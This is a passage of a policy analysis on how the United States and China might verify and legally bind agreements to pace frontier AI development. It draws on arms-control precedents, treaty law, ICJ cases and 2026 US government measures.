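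The claim may be right about one enormous training run in a dedicated facility. It is harder to defend for AI development in 2026, because so much of the research is now inference on the same chips that serve customers.

A cap on chips avoids this problem but also restricts ordinary services. Coe and Vaynman point out that the powers of the 1930s could similarly have limited mechanised armies by banning all motor vehicles, but civilians would have had to do without them too. Negotiators over AI face a less extreme choice between accepting closer inspections and restricting more civilian activity than they want to.

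### What a data centre could give away

A frontier company's data centre may hold its model weights, its training methods and its customers' prompts. An inspector who learned how a company trained its best model could help a rival catch up, which a government worried about its lead wants to prevent. The layout of the cooling and power supply would also help a saboteur.

Intelligence work gives a state more reason to refuse inspections. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions a report in June that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. If any such work runs in a commercial data centre, Chinese inspectors checking a training limit there might be standing next to machines used to attack Chinese networks. Washington would be very unlikely to let them in, even if the company had fully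 complied with the limit.

Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier for a state that is more secretive and whose armed forces have a larger role in the sites inspectors need to see. China is more closed than the United States, and it may also have smuggled chips that it wants to hide. The United States probably has more technical secrets to lose, because its companies have better models. Each government may therefore think the same inspection procedure favours the other.

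One compromise is to inspect commercial data centres and exempt military ones. The nuclear deal with Iran worked roughly like this. Inspectors monitored reactors and centrifuge plants but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a weapon. Coe and Vaynman defend the arrangement, arguing that imperfect monitoring can still deter cheating. The exemption would be more dangerous in an AI agreement, because an exempt data centre with enough chips could carry out an entire forbidden training run. Negotiators would at least have to limit the size of exempt sites, which outsiders could roughly estimate from their power supply.

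### The INF Treaty

American and Soviet negotiators discussed intermediate-range missiles in two rounds, and only the second produced an agreement. In the first, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials then realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal, because it would have given Soviet inspectors access to stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. The CIA recommended having no inspections.

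Between 1985 and 1987 the negotiators found a narrower approach. The United States proposed intrusive inspections at only one production facility, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. According to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet leaders also came to believe that their military opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and that revealing these would be embarrassing but wouldn't change the balance of power.

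Vaynman and Volpe interpret the treaty's end date for inspections as a way to limit how long foreigners could observe military sites. Under an AI agreement, inspectors would probably have to keep returning for as long as the limit applied, because a data centre that stops training can start again, unlike a missile that has been destroyed.

Limits on AI resemble the INF case when they apply to large physical things, such as the biggest data centres and the chips in them. The sensor is an encouraging precedent for the gateways and neutral facilities that engineers propose for data centres, since it let inspectors check one fact without revealing other secrets. But their task was easier because banned missiles differed physically from permitted ones. A forbidden computation may use exactly the same equipment as a permitted one.

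### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, partly disguised as civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it without access to the site. The Russian government admitted the programme only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

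In the game's terms, the cheating lasted almost two decades. A government that thought the weapons were worth having and expected to go undetected for that long would not have found restraint attractive under any plausible discount factor.

Biological weapons are hard to verify for reasons that also apply to AI. Some of the organisms are microscopic and have legitimate uses, and a fermenter can produce a vaccine or a weapon. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts that when governments tried to add a verification protocol in the 1990s, American pharmaceutical companies lobbied against it for fear of losing trade secrets. It recommends inspecting only the largest data centres, perhaps by checking randomly chosen racks for tampering with the remote monitoring equipment.

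AI companies have so far been more welcoming than the pharmaceutical companies were. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the employees' letter calling for tools to pace development. But supporting better tools is a much smaller concession than admitting a rival country's inspectors, and the companies might object once someone proposes a specific procedure.

How closely AI resembles each case depends on what the agreement limits. A cap on the largest data centres is fairly similar to the INF Treaty. A ban on certain research methods, some of which need only a few chips, is much more like the Biological Weapons Convention. A limit on training runs falls between the two, because inspectors can find a large site but need to look inside to learn what it is being used for.

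### Shared fear of losing control

Katzke and Futerman reply that the temptation to cheat may be smaller than the prisoner's dilemma suggests. People who want to race for superintelligence usually assume that it would overpower a great power's armed forces. If so, a state that loses control of it has created something that can defeat its own military. Winning could then be worse than mutual restraint, and the race becomes what they call a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers restraint as long as it believes the other will also show restraint.

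The payoffs from the game can illustrate this. Suppose success in a secret race is still worth 5, loss of control is worth −10, and the chance of losing control is *c*. The average payoff from cheating is then

5(1 − *c*) − 10*c* = 5 − 15*c*

The expected payoff from cheating falls below the payoff from restraint, 3, when *c* is greater than about 13%. A government that puts the risk at 20% expects 2 from cheating. One that puts it at 5% expects 4.25 and is still tempted to cheat. For restraint to hold, both governments must put the risk above that threshold, and each needs evidence that the other does. Katzke and Futerman themselves call for verification, because a state in a trust dilemma will race if it expects its rival to.

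The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that an AI system causing chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, and that Chinese leaders probably fear an American company rushing out a dangerous model more than they fear their own companies. On this view, talks need self-interest more than trust. That self-interest is a good reason to start talking, but a government that mainly fears foreign models could want the other side to slow down while its own companies catch up.

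### Checks that reveal less, and limits that need fewer checks

Fear lowers the amount of inspection an agreement needs, while confidential checks let a host safely allow more of it. Hashes and a neutral facility would make such checks possible for data centres, because inspectors would learn little more than whether a check passed or failed. A neutral organisation could run the checks, but Coe and Vaynman warn that each side would have to trust it to report violations and keep the other side's spies out. Both concerns are reasonable given what happened with inspections in Iraq.

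Governments could instead choose a limit they can check mostly from outside, as the naval powers did. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post, proposes capping how many gigawatts of new data centres each country may build. Each side could watch for the largest new sites by satellite, without needing to see the other's code. The cap would be crude, since existing data centres would keep running. But both governments might accept it years before they accepted inspectors inside their laboratories.

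### An interim deal before a durable one

Some advocates of pacing expect negotiations to begin in a crisis, when leaders would have only weeks to agree. They suggest an interim deal of about three months that would restrict the few data centres capable of the largest training runs. Governments would verify compliance using the intelligence agencies, satellites and inspectors they already have. Meanwhile, they would spend heavily on equipment for a durable deal, which would include more countries and, in the United States, might involve Congress.

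The history of nuclear inspections supports starting with something simple. The International Atomic Energy Agency adopted its model inspection agreement in the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. A three-month deal would also take effect when, in Gan's model, there is the most time to respond to cheating. It would give a secret project little time to get ahead, and governments might tolerate intrusive visits for three months that they would never accept permanently.

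But a short deal loses some of the deterrence of a repeated game, in which a state complies to keep the benefits of future cooperation. If both governments expect the deal to end after one quarter, they have little future cooperation to lose, and each has a reason to spend that quarter preparing to restart quickly. An interim deal therefore works best if both expect a durable one to follow. The parties could make that expectation more credible by agreeing at the outset on the conditions for extending the deal and by limiting new chips in the meantime.

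### Technology or political will?

Those who see political will as the main obstacle argue that human inspectors could do most of the checking now, without new hardware. The United States and China could place inspectors in each other's leading companies, with permission to read messages, code, experiment logs and records of chip use, much of which the companies already keep. A large unauthorised training run would be very hard to hide from someone with that access.

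The loss of secrets might also be smaller than it looks, because information already leaks when employees change jobs, and foreign intelligence agencies are already trying to steal it. Iraq offers some support for the idea that determined people can verify almost anything. After the invasion, inspectors established at modest cost what had happened to the country's weapons programmes, though they had the advantage of an occupying army.

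Hawks agree that political will is missing but draw the opposite conclusion. The National Institute for Public Policy mocks the assumption that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their political goals. The Council on Foreign Relations article questions whether China would join a pause and suggests that China's interest in safeguards is largely an attempt to reduce the American advantage. According to the Center for American Progress, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "we can't pause" because the Chinese wouldn't. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that in nuclear arms control, both sides have to be seriously open to a deal before it is worth asking how to enforce one.

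The best argument for verification technology is that political will depends partly on how much inspections would reveal. Officials who refuse to open a data centre to a rival may agree to install a sensor there. Coe and Vaynman believe domestic opposition to arms control is usually so strong because the inspections needed to satisfy hawks would reveal too much.

They also point out that talks to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964, while similar talks succeeded in the early 1970s, after satellites had improved. Vaynman and Volpe attribute that success mainly to the fact that military missiles had come to look less like civilian rockets. On either account, a technical change helped make a deal possible between the same two rivals.

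The proposal to put foreign inspectors inside companies would give them access to almost everything a government most wants to protect. An official responsible for stopping Chinese espionage is unlikely to be reassured that the secrets are leaking anyway, and an inspector's access becomes more valuable as a company's security improves.

The INF Treaty doesn't settle the dispute, because between the two rounds negotiators gained a less revealing way to inspect and Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in Moscow. Vaynman's book on arms control, summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), argues that the uncertainty caused by changes of leadership or social unrest can make agreements possible. That would give political timing a larger role than an explanation based on the sensor does.

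Political will looks like a bigger obstacle than inspection technology for an AI agreement lasting a few months, since frightened governments could accept crude inspections and the leaks they cause. Technology matters more for an agreement lasting years, because each visit would add to what a rival knows and the fear that justified the visits might fade. A government could learn something about its rival's motives by offering reciprocal checks at one commercial data centre with equipment that reveals very little. If the rival refused even that, protecting secrets would be a less convincing explanation for its refusal.

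## What makes a commitment between states legally binding

Whether an agreement between governments is legally binding depends on whether they meant to create a legal obligation. This has little to do with how precise the agreement is or how well anyone can verify it. Two governments could promise to permit no training run above 10^27 FLOP, and agree on how to check compliance, as a purely political commitment. A treaty in which each side promised to "seek to moderate" AI development would be binding, even though it would require almost nothing.

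### The basic rule

The main rules are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Article 2 defines a treaty as "an international agreement concluded between States in written form and governed by international law". The agreement may consist of one document or several and may have any name. An exchange of letters can therefore be a treaty, and calling a document a "joint statement" doesn't by itself prevent it from being binding.

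The phrase "governed by international law" excludes ordinary contracts, such as a lease under English law between two governments. It also excludes political commitments, which no body of law governs. If two presidents announce that they will stay in touch about AI accidents, they have probably made a political commitment.

Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires the parties to a treaty in force to perform it in good faith. Major treaties usually enter into force only after both states have ratified them, or formally confirmed their consent. Until then, Article 18 requires a state that has signed to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. A state that had signed a cap on training runs would not yet have to observe the cap, but it would find it hard to defend rushing through an enormous run before ratification. Under Article 27, a state can't use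 its own law as an excuse for failing to perform a treaty.

China joined the Vienna Convention in 1997. The United States signed it in 1970 but never ratified it, so the convention doesn't apply between the two as a treaty. Its main rules still bind both countries because they are also customary law, which applies even to states that haven't joined the convention. LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a guide from the International Trade Centre, describes the whole convention as a codification of established custom, which is too strong for some of its procedural details, including the notice periods discussed below.

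A spoken agreement can also be binding under customary international law, although the convention doesn't cover it. But each government may later remember the agreement differently.

### What the wording suggests

Diplomats use fairly standard vocabulary to signal whether they intend a document to be legally binding. British government guidance, for example, lists the words officials should avoid in a document that isn't meant to be a treaty. The table applies the usual conventions to an imaginary limit on AI training.

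| Purpose | Usual treaty wording | Usual political wording |
|---|---|---|
| Promising to act | "Each Party shall limit training runs" | "Each side will limit" or "intends to limit training runs" |
| Recording a joint decision | "The Parties agree" | "The two sides decided" or "share the view" |
| Stating a belief | Mostly in the preamble | "The two sides affirm that humans should control AI" |
| Starting | "This Agreement shall enter into force" | "This arrangement will take effect" |

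"Affirm" is the weakest of these verbs, because a government that affirms a principle hasn't said what it will do. "Will" is harder to interpret, because British officials use it to avoid an obligation, but an American lawyer may read it as a firm promise. The two governments have disagreed about the status of defence memoranda for this reason. Translation adds to the difficulty, because the Chinese word *ying*, which official translators render as "shall" in treaties, can also mean "should".

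A document's vocabulary is good evidence of what its drafters wanted, but judges have found obligations in documents that looked informal and none in others that were full of strong verbs.

### When a joint text binds

On 31 May 1975, during a dispute over rights to the Aegean seabed, the prime ministers of Greece and Turkey met in Brussels and gave the press a joint communiqué that neither had signed or initialled. It recorded their decision that the two countries' problems should be resolved by negotiation and, on the seabed, by the International Court of Justice. The original French for "should be resolved" was *doivent être résolus*, which can also mean "must be resolved". The next year Greece took the dispute to the court alone, and Turkey objected that a joint communiqué was not an agreement under international law.

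The International Court of Justice (1978), the United Nations' court for disputes between states, rejected Turkey's general point. The judges knew of no rule that would prevent a communiqué from being an international agreement. They said that whether it was one depended above all on its terms and the circumstances in which the governments drew it up. The court still declined to hear the case, by 12 votes to 2.

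Those circumstances favoured Turkey. Before the meeting, Turkey had offered to go to court jointly, after talks and under a special agreement that would define the questions. At Brussels the prime ministers also moved a meeting of experts on the seabed to an earlier date, which would have made little sense if each had just given the other the right to sue. Greece continued to describe a special agreement as necessary after the meeting, and the judges found no evidence that it had mentioned using the communiqué to sue alone before it filed the case.

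This case does not prove that communiqués never bind. The judges decided only that the two prime ministers had not accepted at that time that either country could sue alone. They expressly left the two governments to consider what else the communiqué might imply.

Sixteen years later the court reached the opposite result about a document that looked almost as modest. Since 1976, Saudi Arabia had been mediating between Qatar and Bahrain, which both claimed the same islands and areas of sea. At a Gulf summit in Doha in December 1990, the three countries' foreign ministers signed minutes of their consultations. According to the minutes, Qatar and Bahrain reaffirmed their earlier commitments, the Saudi king had until May 1991 to find a settlement, and after that the parties could take the matter to the court. Qatar did so in July 1991.

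Bahrain's foreign minister then said that he had been prepared to sign only a political understanding, and that under Bahrain's constitution a treaty about territory could take effect only after being enacted as law. In *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain* (1994), the International Court of Justice ruled against Bahrain by 15 votes to 1. The minutes were more than a record of a conversation because they listed commitments that the governments had accepted, some of them for immediate application. The judges found it unnecessary to consider what either minister had privately intended, because Bahrain's minister had signed a text containing such commitments and could not later claim that he had meant it only as a political understanding.

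Bahrain also pointed out that Qatar had waited six months before applying to register the minutes with the United Nations, and had not followed its own constitutional procedure for treaties. The court rejected both arguments. Under the UN Charter, a party can't rely on an unregistered treaty before the court or any other UN body, but the treaty is still binding.

Even when a text is clearly binding, judges can disagree about what it requires. Qatar and Bahrain still disputed what they had agreed to. Bahrain had insisted on changing "either of the two parties" to "the two parties" in the draft, and believed that this prevented Qatar from bringing a case alone. In a follow-up judgment in 1995, summarised by the United Nations, the court went back to letters from 1987 in which both rulers had accepted that all the disputed matters "shall be referred" to it. The court let Qatar's case proceed,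 but only by 10 votes to 5.

In 1978 the court used Greece and Turkey's behaviour after their meeting to confirm its interpretation, but in 1994 it gave Qatar's delay no weight. The best explanation is probably that the Doha minutes were clearer, since the judges said that a contrary intention could not override the actual terms. A government that wants to keep a commitment political should therefore say so in the text before anyone signs.

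A declaration that states have signed may not be legally binding, as the South China Sea arbitration shows. The Philippines began the case against China in 2013 under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. China refused to take part, but it argued in a position paper that the two countries had already agreed to settle such disputes by negotiation. It relied partly on a declaration that China and the South-East Asian states of ASEAN had signed in 2002. The arbitrators unanimously rejected China's argument. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Tribunal Renders Award on Jurisdiction and Admissibility; Will Hold Further Hearings* (2015) reports that they found the declaration to be a political agreement that its signatories had not meant to be legally binding.

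The declaration resembled a treaty in that foreign ministers had signed it, it called their states "Parties", and it used the verb "undertake". But much of it repeated existing obligations or listed things the parties might explore together. In 2000, during the negotiations, China's foreign ministry had described the planned text as a political document, not a legal one. The arbitrators could use that remark because it predated both the signing and the dispute they were deciding, whereas Bahrain's minister gave his account only after Qatar had sued.

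### When a government binds itself alone

A state can also take on an obligation by announcing it, without any agreement. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand each sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. While the cases were pending, French officials made a series of statements about the tests.

On 8 June 1974 the French president's office announced that France would be in a position to move to underground explosions after that summer's series of nuclear tests. Two days later the French embassy told New Zealand that the coming atmospheric tests would be the last "in the normal course of events", a phrase that New Zealand's government took as an escape clause. On 25 July the president said at a press conference that he had made clear this round would be the last. In October the defence minister said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975, and agreed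 that he had dropped the earlier qualification.

The International Court of Justice (1974) held that France's public statements that it would stop atmospheric nuclear tests, taken together, were legally binding. A state that publicly makes a promise, intending to be bound, must keep it, even if the promise is only spoken and no other state accepts it or gives anything in return. Judges should interpret such a promise narrowly, because the state is limiting its own freedom, but the state can't simply change its mind. The court applied the same principles to Australia's claim in *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974).

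This reasoning is weakest on whether France intended to be bound. France had not come to court, had always maintained that its tests were legal, and had never said it was accepting a duty to stop. The judges inferred the intention from how public the French statements were and from the likelihood that other states would rely on them. The court used the statements to end New Zealand's case, although New Zealand did not think it had received a proper assurance.

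The court was more cautious in 1986, in a boundary dispute between Burkina Faso and Mali. Mali's head of state had told a journalist that his country would accept the findings of a mediation commission. The judges held that his statement didn't bind Mali, because the two countries could have made a formal agreement. The United States and China could also make one, so if either country's president told reporters that his country would slow down AI development, a court would probably not treat the remark as binding.

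A binding promise may cover very little. When France resumed underground tests in 1995, New Zealand asked the court to reopen its case. The judges refused because the 1974 judgment had concerned only atmospheric tests. Similarly, a public promise to stop large training runs would presumably leave a state free to use inference for AI research, however much that sped up its progress.

The International Law Commission's *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006) sets out the law in ten short principles. The commission is a UN body of legal experts, and its principles are guidance and not a treaty. The main ones are:

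- A public declaration can bind a state if it shows that the state wants to be bound. One looks at the content, the circumstances and the reactions of other states.
- The person speaking must have authority to bind the state. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers have it because of their office, while other officials may have it within their own field.
- The terms must be clear and specific, and any doubt about their scope favours a narrow interpretation.
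- The declaration creates no obligation for other states unless they clearly accept one.
- The state can't revoke a binding declaration arbitrarily. What matters is whether the declaration has terms on revocation, how far others have relied on it and whether circumstances have changed fundamentally.

Under these principles, an American promise to pause would create no duty for China. The chief executive of an AI company can't bind the United States, even if the company builds the models the promise covers.

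### How each state makes a commitment at home

In American law, "treaty" has a narrower meaning than in the Vienna Convention. It refers to an agreement that the president ratifies after two-thirds of the senators present have approved it (67 if all 100 attend). The United States makes most of its binding international agreements as executive agreements instead. Congress may approve one by a simple majority in both houses, an earlier treaty may authorise it, or the president may rely on his own constitutional powers. Agreements made by any of these routes are equally binding under international law.

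A special rule for arms control, in US law since 1961, bars the president from obliging the country to limit its armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or legislation. Congress approved the first American–Soviet cap on missile launchers, the SALT Interim Agreement of 1972, by joint resolution. Lawyers could argue about whether a cap on commercial data centres limits "armaments", and a president who wanted a quick deal would have an incentive to say it doesn't.

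The president might still need Congress to enforce an agreement, because private companies run most of the data centres. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that an international obligation doesn't automatically become law that American courts can enforce, and that the president can't make it enforceable alone. The United States could therefore owe China a cap on training runs while its government lacked the legal power to impose that cap on OpenAI or Anthropic. If a company then exceeded the cap, the United States would be in breach and, under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, couldn't use its domestic law as an excuse.

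Congress also requires the executive to report some promises that aren't binding. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the executive to send Congress the texts of international agreements other than treaties. An amendment in effect since September 2023 requires monthly reports and extends them to "qualifying non-binding instruments", which are broadly documents that could significantly affect foreign policy or that senior members of the foreign affairs committees ask about. Documents made under the authority of the Defense Department or an intelligence agency are excluded, so Congress might not receive an understanding on military AI this way. Reporting a document doesn't change its legal force, but the State Department's classification is useful evidence of whether the administration considers it binding.

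China's 1990 law on the procedure for concluding treaties likewise covers other documents that have the nature of a treaty, whatever they are called. The State Council, China's cabinet, concludes them. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements, and the president ratifies them in accordance with its decision. Those that need ratification include political treaties, agreements about territory, agreements that conflict with Chinese law, and any others that the parties have made subject to ratification. Some lesser agreements need the State Council's approval, and others only have to be filed with it.

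The Standing Committee is very unlikely to reject a treaty that China's leaders have negotiated, but the US Senate might well reject one, as it did in 1999 with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, three years after President Clinton signed it. China signed that treaty on the same day as the United States but has not ratified it. A Chinese negotiator therefore has good reason to ask early which American procedure the president plans to use.

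A government that skips its own domestic procedure usually can't escape the commitment, as Bahrain found. Article 46 of the Vienna Convention makes an exception when the violation was manifest and concerned a domestic rule of fundamental importance. Courts have rarely applied this exception.

### Leaving, suspending and going to court

A binding agreement need not be permanent, and arms control treaties normally allow a party to leave. The INF Treaty let either side withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, and the United States used this clause to leave in 2019. If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it. The departing state must then give at least twelve months' notice.

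The notice period for withdrawal would be one of the most important terms in a pacing agreement. In Gan's model, a follower that restarts two years into a pause catches up in just under six months. If the follower had to give six months' notice and kept complying during that time, its rival would have time to prepare, but one month's notice would leave very little. A notice period does not help against a state that cheats instead of withdrawing.

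Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if one party to a bilateral treaty commits a material breach, the other may terminate the treaty or suspend all or part of it. A breach is material if it violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. A secret training run far above the limit would qualify, while a report filed a week late probably would not. The convention also requires a state to give at least three months' notice before suspending, except in cases of special urgency.

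A three-month wait could be too long for AI. If inspectors discovered a forbidden training run three months after it began and the United States then waited another three, the delay would use up the whole six-month lead that Scher and colleagues attributed to American companies. The United States could claim urgency, or argue that the three-month period doesn't apply to a country outside the convention, since customary law is less exact about timing. Negotiators could avoid that dispute by including a right to suspend the agreement within days of a serious finding.

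Someone also has to decide whether a state has breached its commitment, and no court has automatic power to do so. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented, which they can do in the treaty itself, in a special agreement or in a general declaration accepting its jurisdiction. The People's Republic of China has no such declaration. The United States ended its own in 1986, after Nicaragua had used it to sue over American support for the Contra rebels. A state that wins a case can ask the UN Security Council to act on the judgment, but the United States and China can each veto a resolution to do so. In October 1986, the United States vetoed a resolution calling for compliance with the court's June ruling in Nicaragua's favor.

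The law of the sea is unusual because states that join its main convention accept compulsory procedures, including arbitration, for many disputes. The arbitrators in the Philippines' case against China held that China's absence didn't remove their jurisdiction and that no party may exempt itself generally from the convention's system for settling disputes. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs rejected the arbitration, claiming that China, as a sovereign state and a party to the convention, could choose its own means of settlement. The arbitrators ruled largely for the Philippines in 2016, and China declared the award null and void.

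Given this record, neither government seems likely to let foreign judges rule on its most sensitive data centres. A joint commission like the INF Treaty's, in which officials from both sides raise suspected breaches privately, is more plausible. It would help to resolve misunderstandings but couldn't overrule a government that denied a breach.

### The dispute over the Sino-British Joint Declaration

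Britain and China signed a joint declaration on Hong Kong's future in December 1984, ratified it and registered it with the United Nations. China stated that its basic policies for the territory, including a high degree of autonomy, would remain unchanged for 50 years after the 1997 handover. The declaration presents these policies as statements by China alone, but in paragraph 7 the two governments "agree to implement the preceding declarations".

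In June 2017 a spokesman for China's foreign ministry said that the Sino-British Joint Declaration was a historical document with no practical significance and did not bind the central government in how it administered Hong Kong. Britain replied that the declaration was a treaty in force. In 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong and new rules for disqualifying its legislators. Britain said that the disqualification rules breached the declaration, and in March 2021 it declared China in a state of ongoing non-compliance. Beijing maintains that Britain's role ended with the handover, and that the promises about Hong Kong were Chinese policy, not a commitment to Britain.

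Britain has a much stronger legal argument that the 1984 Sino-British Joint Declaration is binding than China has that it isn't. Governments don't normally ratify a purely political statement, and in paragraph 7 both governments agreed to carry out the policies China had declared. Even if China's promises had been purely unilateral, China would have to explain why they weren't binding, since the International Court of Justice held in the 1974 Nuclear Tests cases that France was bound by its public statements that it would stop atmospheric testing.

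But the declaration contains no clause that sends disputes to a court, and Britain had no other way to bring China before one. Britain acted alone instead, for example by suspending its extradition treaty with Hong Kong and opening a new visa route for many of its residents. An American official could reasonably conclude that a Chinese signature on an AI treaty would be worth little without verification and a quick way to respond, and a Chinese official could draw a similar conclusion about American signatures from the Nicaragua case.

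### A checklist for a new text

1. Is there a single text that both governments accept? If each has published only its own account of a meeting, the case for a binding agreement is weak from the start.
2. Does the text state its own legal status? A sentence to the effect that it creates no rights or obligations under international law comes close to settling the matter.
3. Who signed it or announced it? A president, premier or foreign minister can bind the state, but the head of an AI agency may need specific authority.
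4. Which verb goes with the actual limit? "Shall" in a clause about holding annual meetings has no effect on a clause in which the parties "intend" to slow down.
5. Are there clauses on ratification, entry into force, withdrawal and disputes? Drafters seldom bother with these in a political document.
6. What did officials say about its status before and during the signing? Give much less weight to explanations that they offer after a quarrel has begun.
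7. What did each government do with it at home? Look for a vote in the Senate or Congress, the State Department's classification, a decision by the Standing Committee or State Council, and registration with the United Nations.
8. Could an inspector tell whether a party had broken it? Numbers, dates and definitions make an obligation useful, but they don't prove that one exists.
9. If the text is binding, when does it take effect, how quickly can a party leave, who decides whether there has been a breach, and what may the other side then do?

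## Announced frameworks, political promises and commitments that can be enforced

Most of what governments and companies promised about AI in 2026 fails that checklist at the first question, because no second state accepted the text. Commentators still describe these promises as "binding" or "voluntary", as if one word could settle what they are worth. Four separate questions matter:

- Does whoever made the promise owe it to another state?
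- Is it law in any legal system?
- Could an outsider see a breach?
- Would a breach cost anything?

A commitment can be legally binding without being easy to verify or owed to another state. The Soviet Union's promise to other states not to make biological weapons was legally binding, but for almost two decades nobody could prove the breach. A speed limit in Ohio is also law, and drivers who break it can be fined, but it creates no obligation to China.

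### How to rate a promise

In *The Concept of Legalization* (2000), Abbott, Keohane and colleagues rate commitments on three scales. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds the parties. Precision is how clearly the rule defines what they must do. Delegation is how much authority they have given a third party, such as a court, to interpret and apply it.

A commitment can be high on one scale and low on another. American–Soviet arms control treaties were high on obligation and precision but low on delegation, since no court could rule on them. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War statement of principles for Europe, was moderately precise, but its signatories made clear that it wasn't legally binding. The Group of Seven, a club of rich democracies, is low on all three.

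Precision matters more in agreements between states than in domestic law. A law against reckless driving works because a court decides what counts as reckless. If two governments promised to develop AI "responsibly", each would decide for itself what that meant. But a precise rule can still be lax. As Abbott and colleagues point out, someone who normally drives at 50 miles per hour may slow down for a sign that reads "drive slowly" but not for a limit of 55. A cap of 10^27 FLOP per training run would not constrain a laboratory whose biggest planned run is 10^26.

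The scheme leaves out compliance by design, so a treaty could score high on every scale while one party secretly broke it. Nor can a government use the scheme to judge whether another means what it promises. The political scientist James Fearon's distinction between cheap talk and costly signals helps with that judgment. Sincere and insincere governments can both use cheap talk because it requires no sacrifice, but an insincere government would be less willing to send a costly signal. A government can accept a loss at the outset or arrange to suffer one later if it breaks its word. Fearon calls these sinking costs and tying hands. He was mainly explaining how states make threats believable, but a promise of restraint raises the same problem.

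Suppose Washington thinks there is a 50% chance that Beijing sincerely intends to slow down. If sincere and insincere governments would all say that humans must control AI, hearing Beijing say it leaves the estimate at 50%. But if 80% of sincere governments and only 20% of insincere ones would admit foreign inspectors to a large data centre, an offer to admit them raises the estimate to 80%.

Sunk costs don't deter a government from cheating later in a long agreement. Spending a billion dollars on monitoring equipment shows that it is serious, but the money is gone whether or not it complies. If the deal instead cut off its supply of foreign chips whenever it turned inspectors away, it would still have a reason to comply years later.

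### The American order and the framework nobody has published

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave government agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the developers of advanced models. It would work roughly like this:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model in development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified test of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.
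2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose which partners get early access, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

The order legally binds the agencies, which "shall" do these things, but it places no duty on the developers. It expressly doesn't authorise a mandatory licence or permit for new models, and it gives nobody a right to sue. It also has little to do with pace, since a laboratory could complete all three steps while training its next model at full speed. Just Security notes that the order gives no purpose for the 30 days of access.

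A White House official told Semafor that the White House AI framework was ready by the 1 August deadline. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before a briefing on 4 August. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump on 9 September to publish it, and the Center for American Progress reports that others have sued for its release. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders didn't know, including which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments. The US would have to settle the question of sharing before it could offer China any joint testing.

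The framework may be less voluntary than its name suggests. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that the order had created an involuntary licensing system. By then the administration had withdrawn public access to Anthropic's model Fable, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary in name only. In September, the Center for American Progress added that the US government had used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable off the market for weeks.

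These examples are good evidence that a company defying the White House could face serious consequences. But those consequences came from export law and informal pressure, so no published rule specifies when a company will face them. They also fall on the company rather than the government. The administration could quietly drop the framework without breaking any promise to China. The framework also doesn't cover Chinese open-weight models, according to the Center for American Progress, which makes it an unusual case of American policy restricting American companies more than their Chinese rivals.

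### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- Controls inside the company monitor what models can do during training and deployment, and stop them from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
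- An internal team checks that the controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new regulatory requirements. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the chief executives of Microsoft and AMD among those who attended the meeting but didn't sign. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord specifies no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore both report a successful audit after passing quite different tests.

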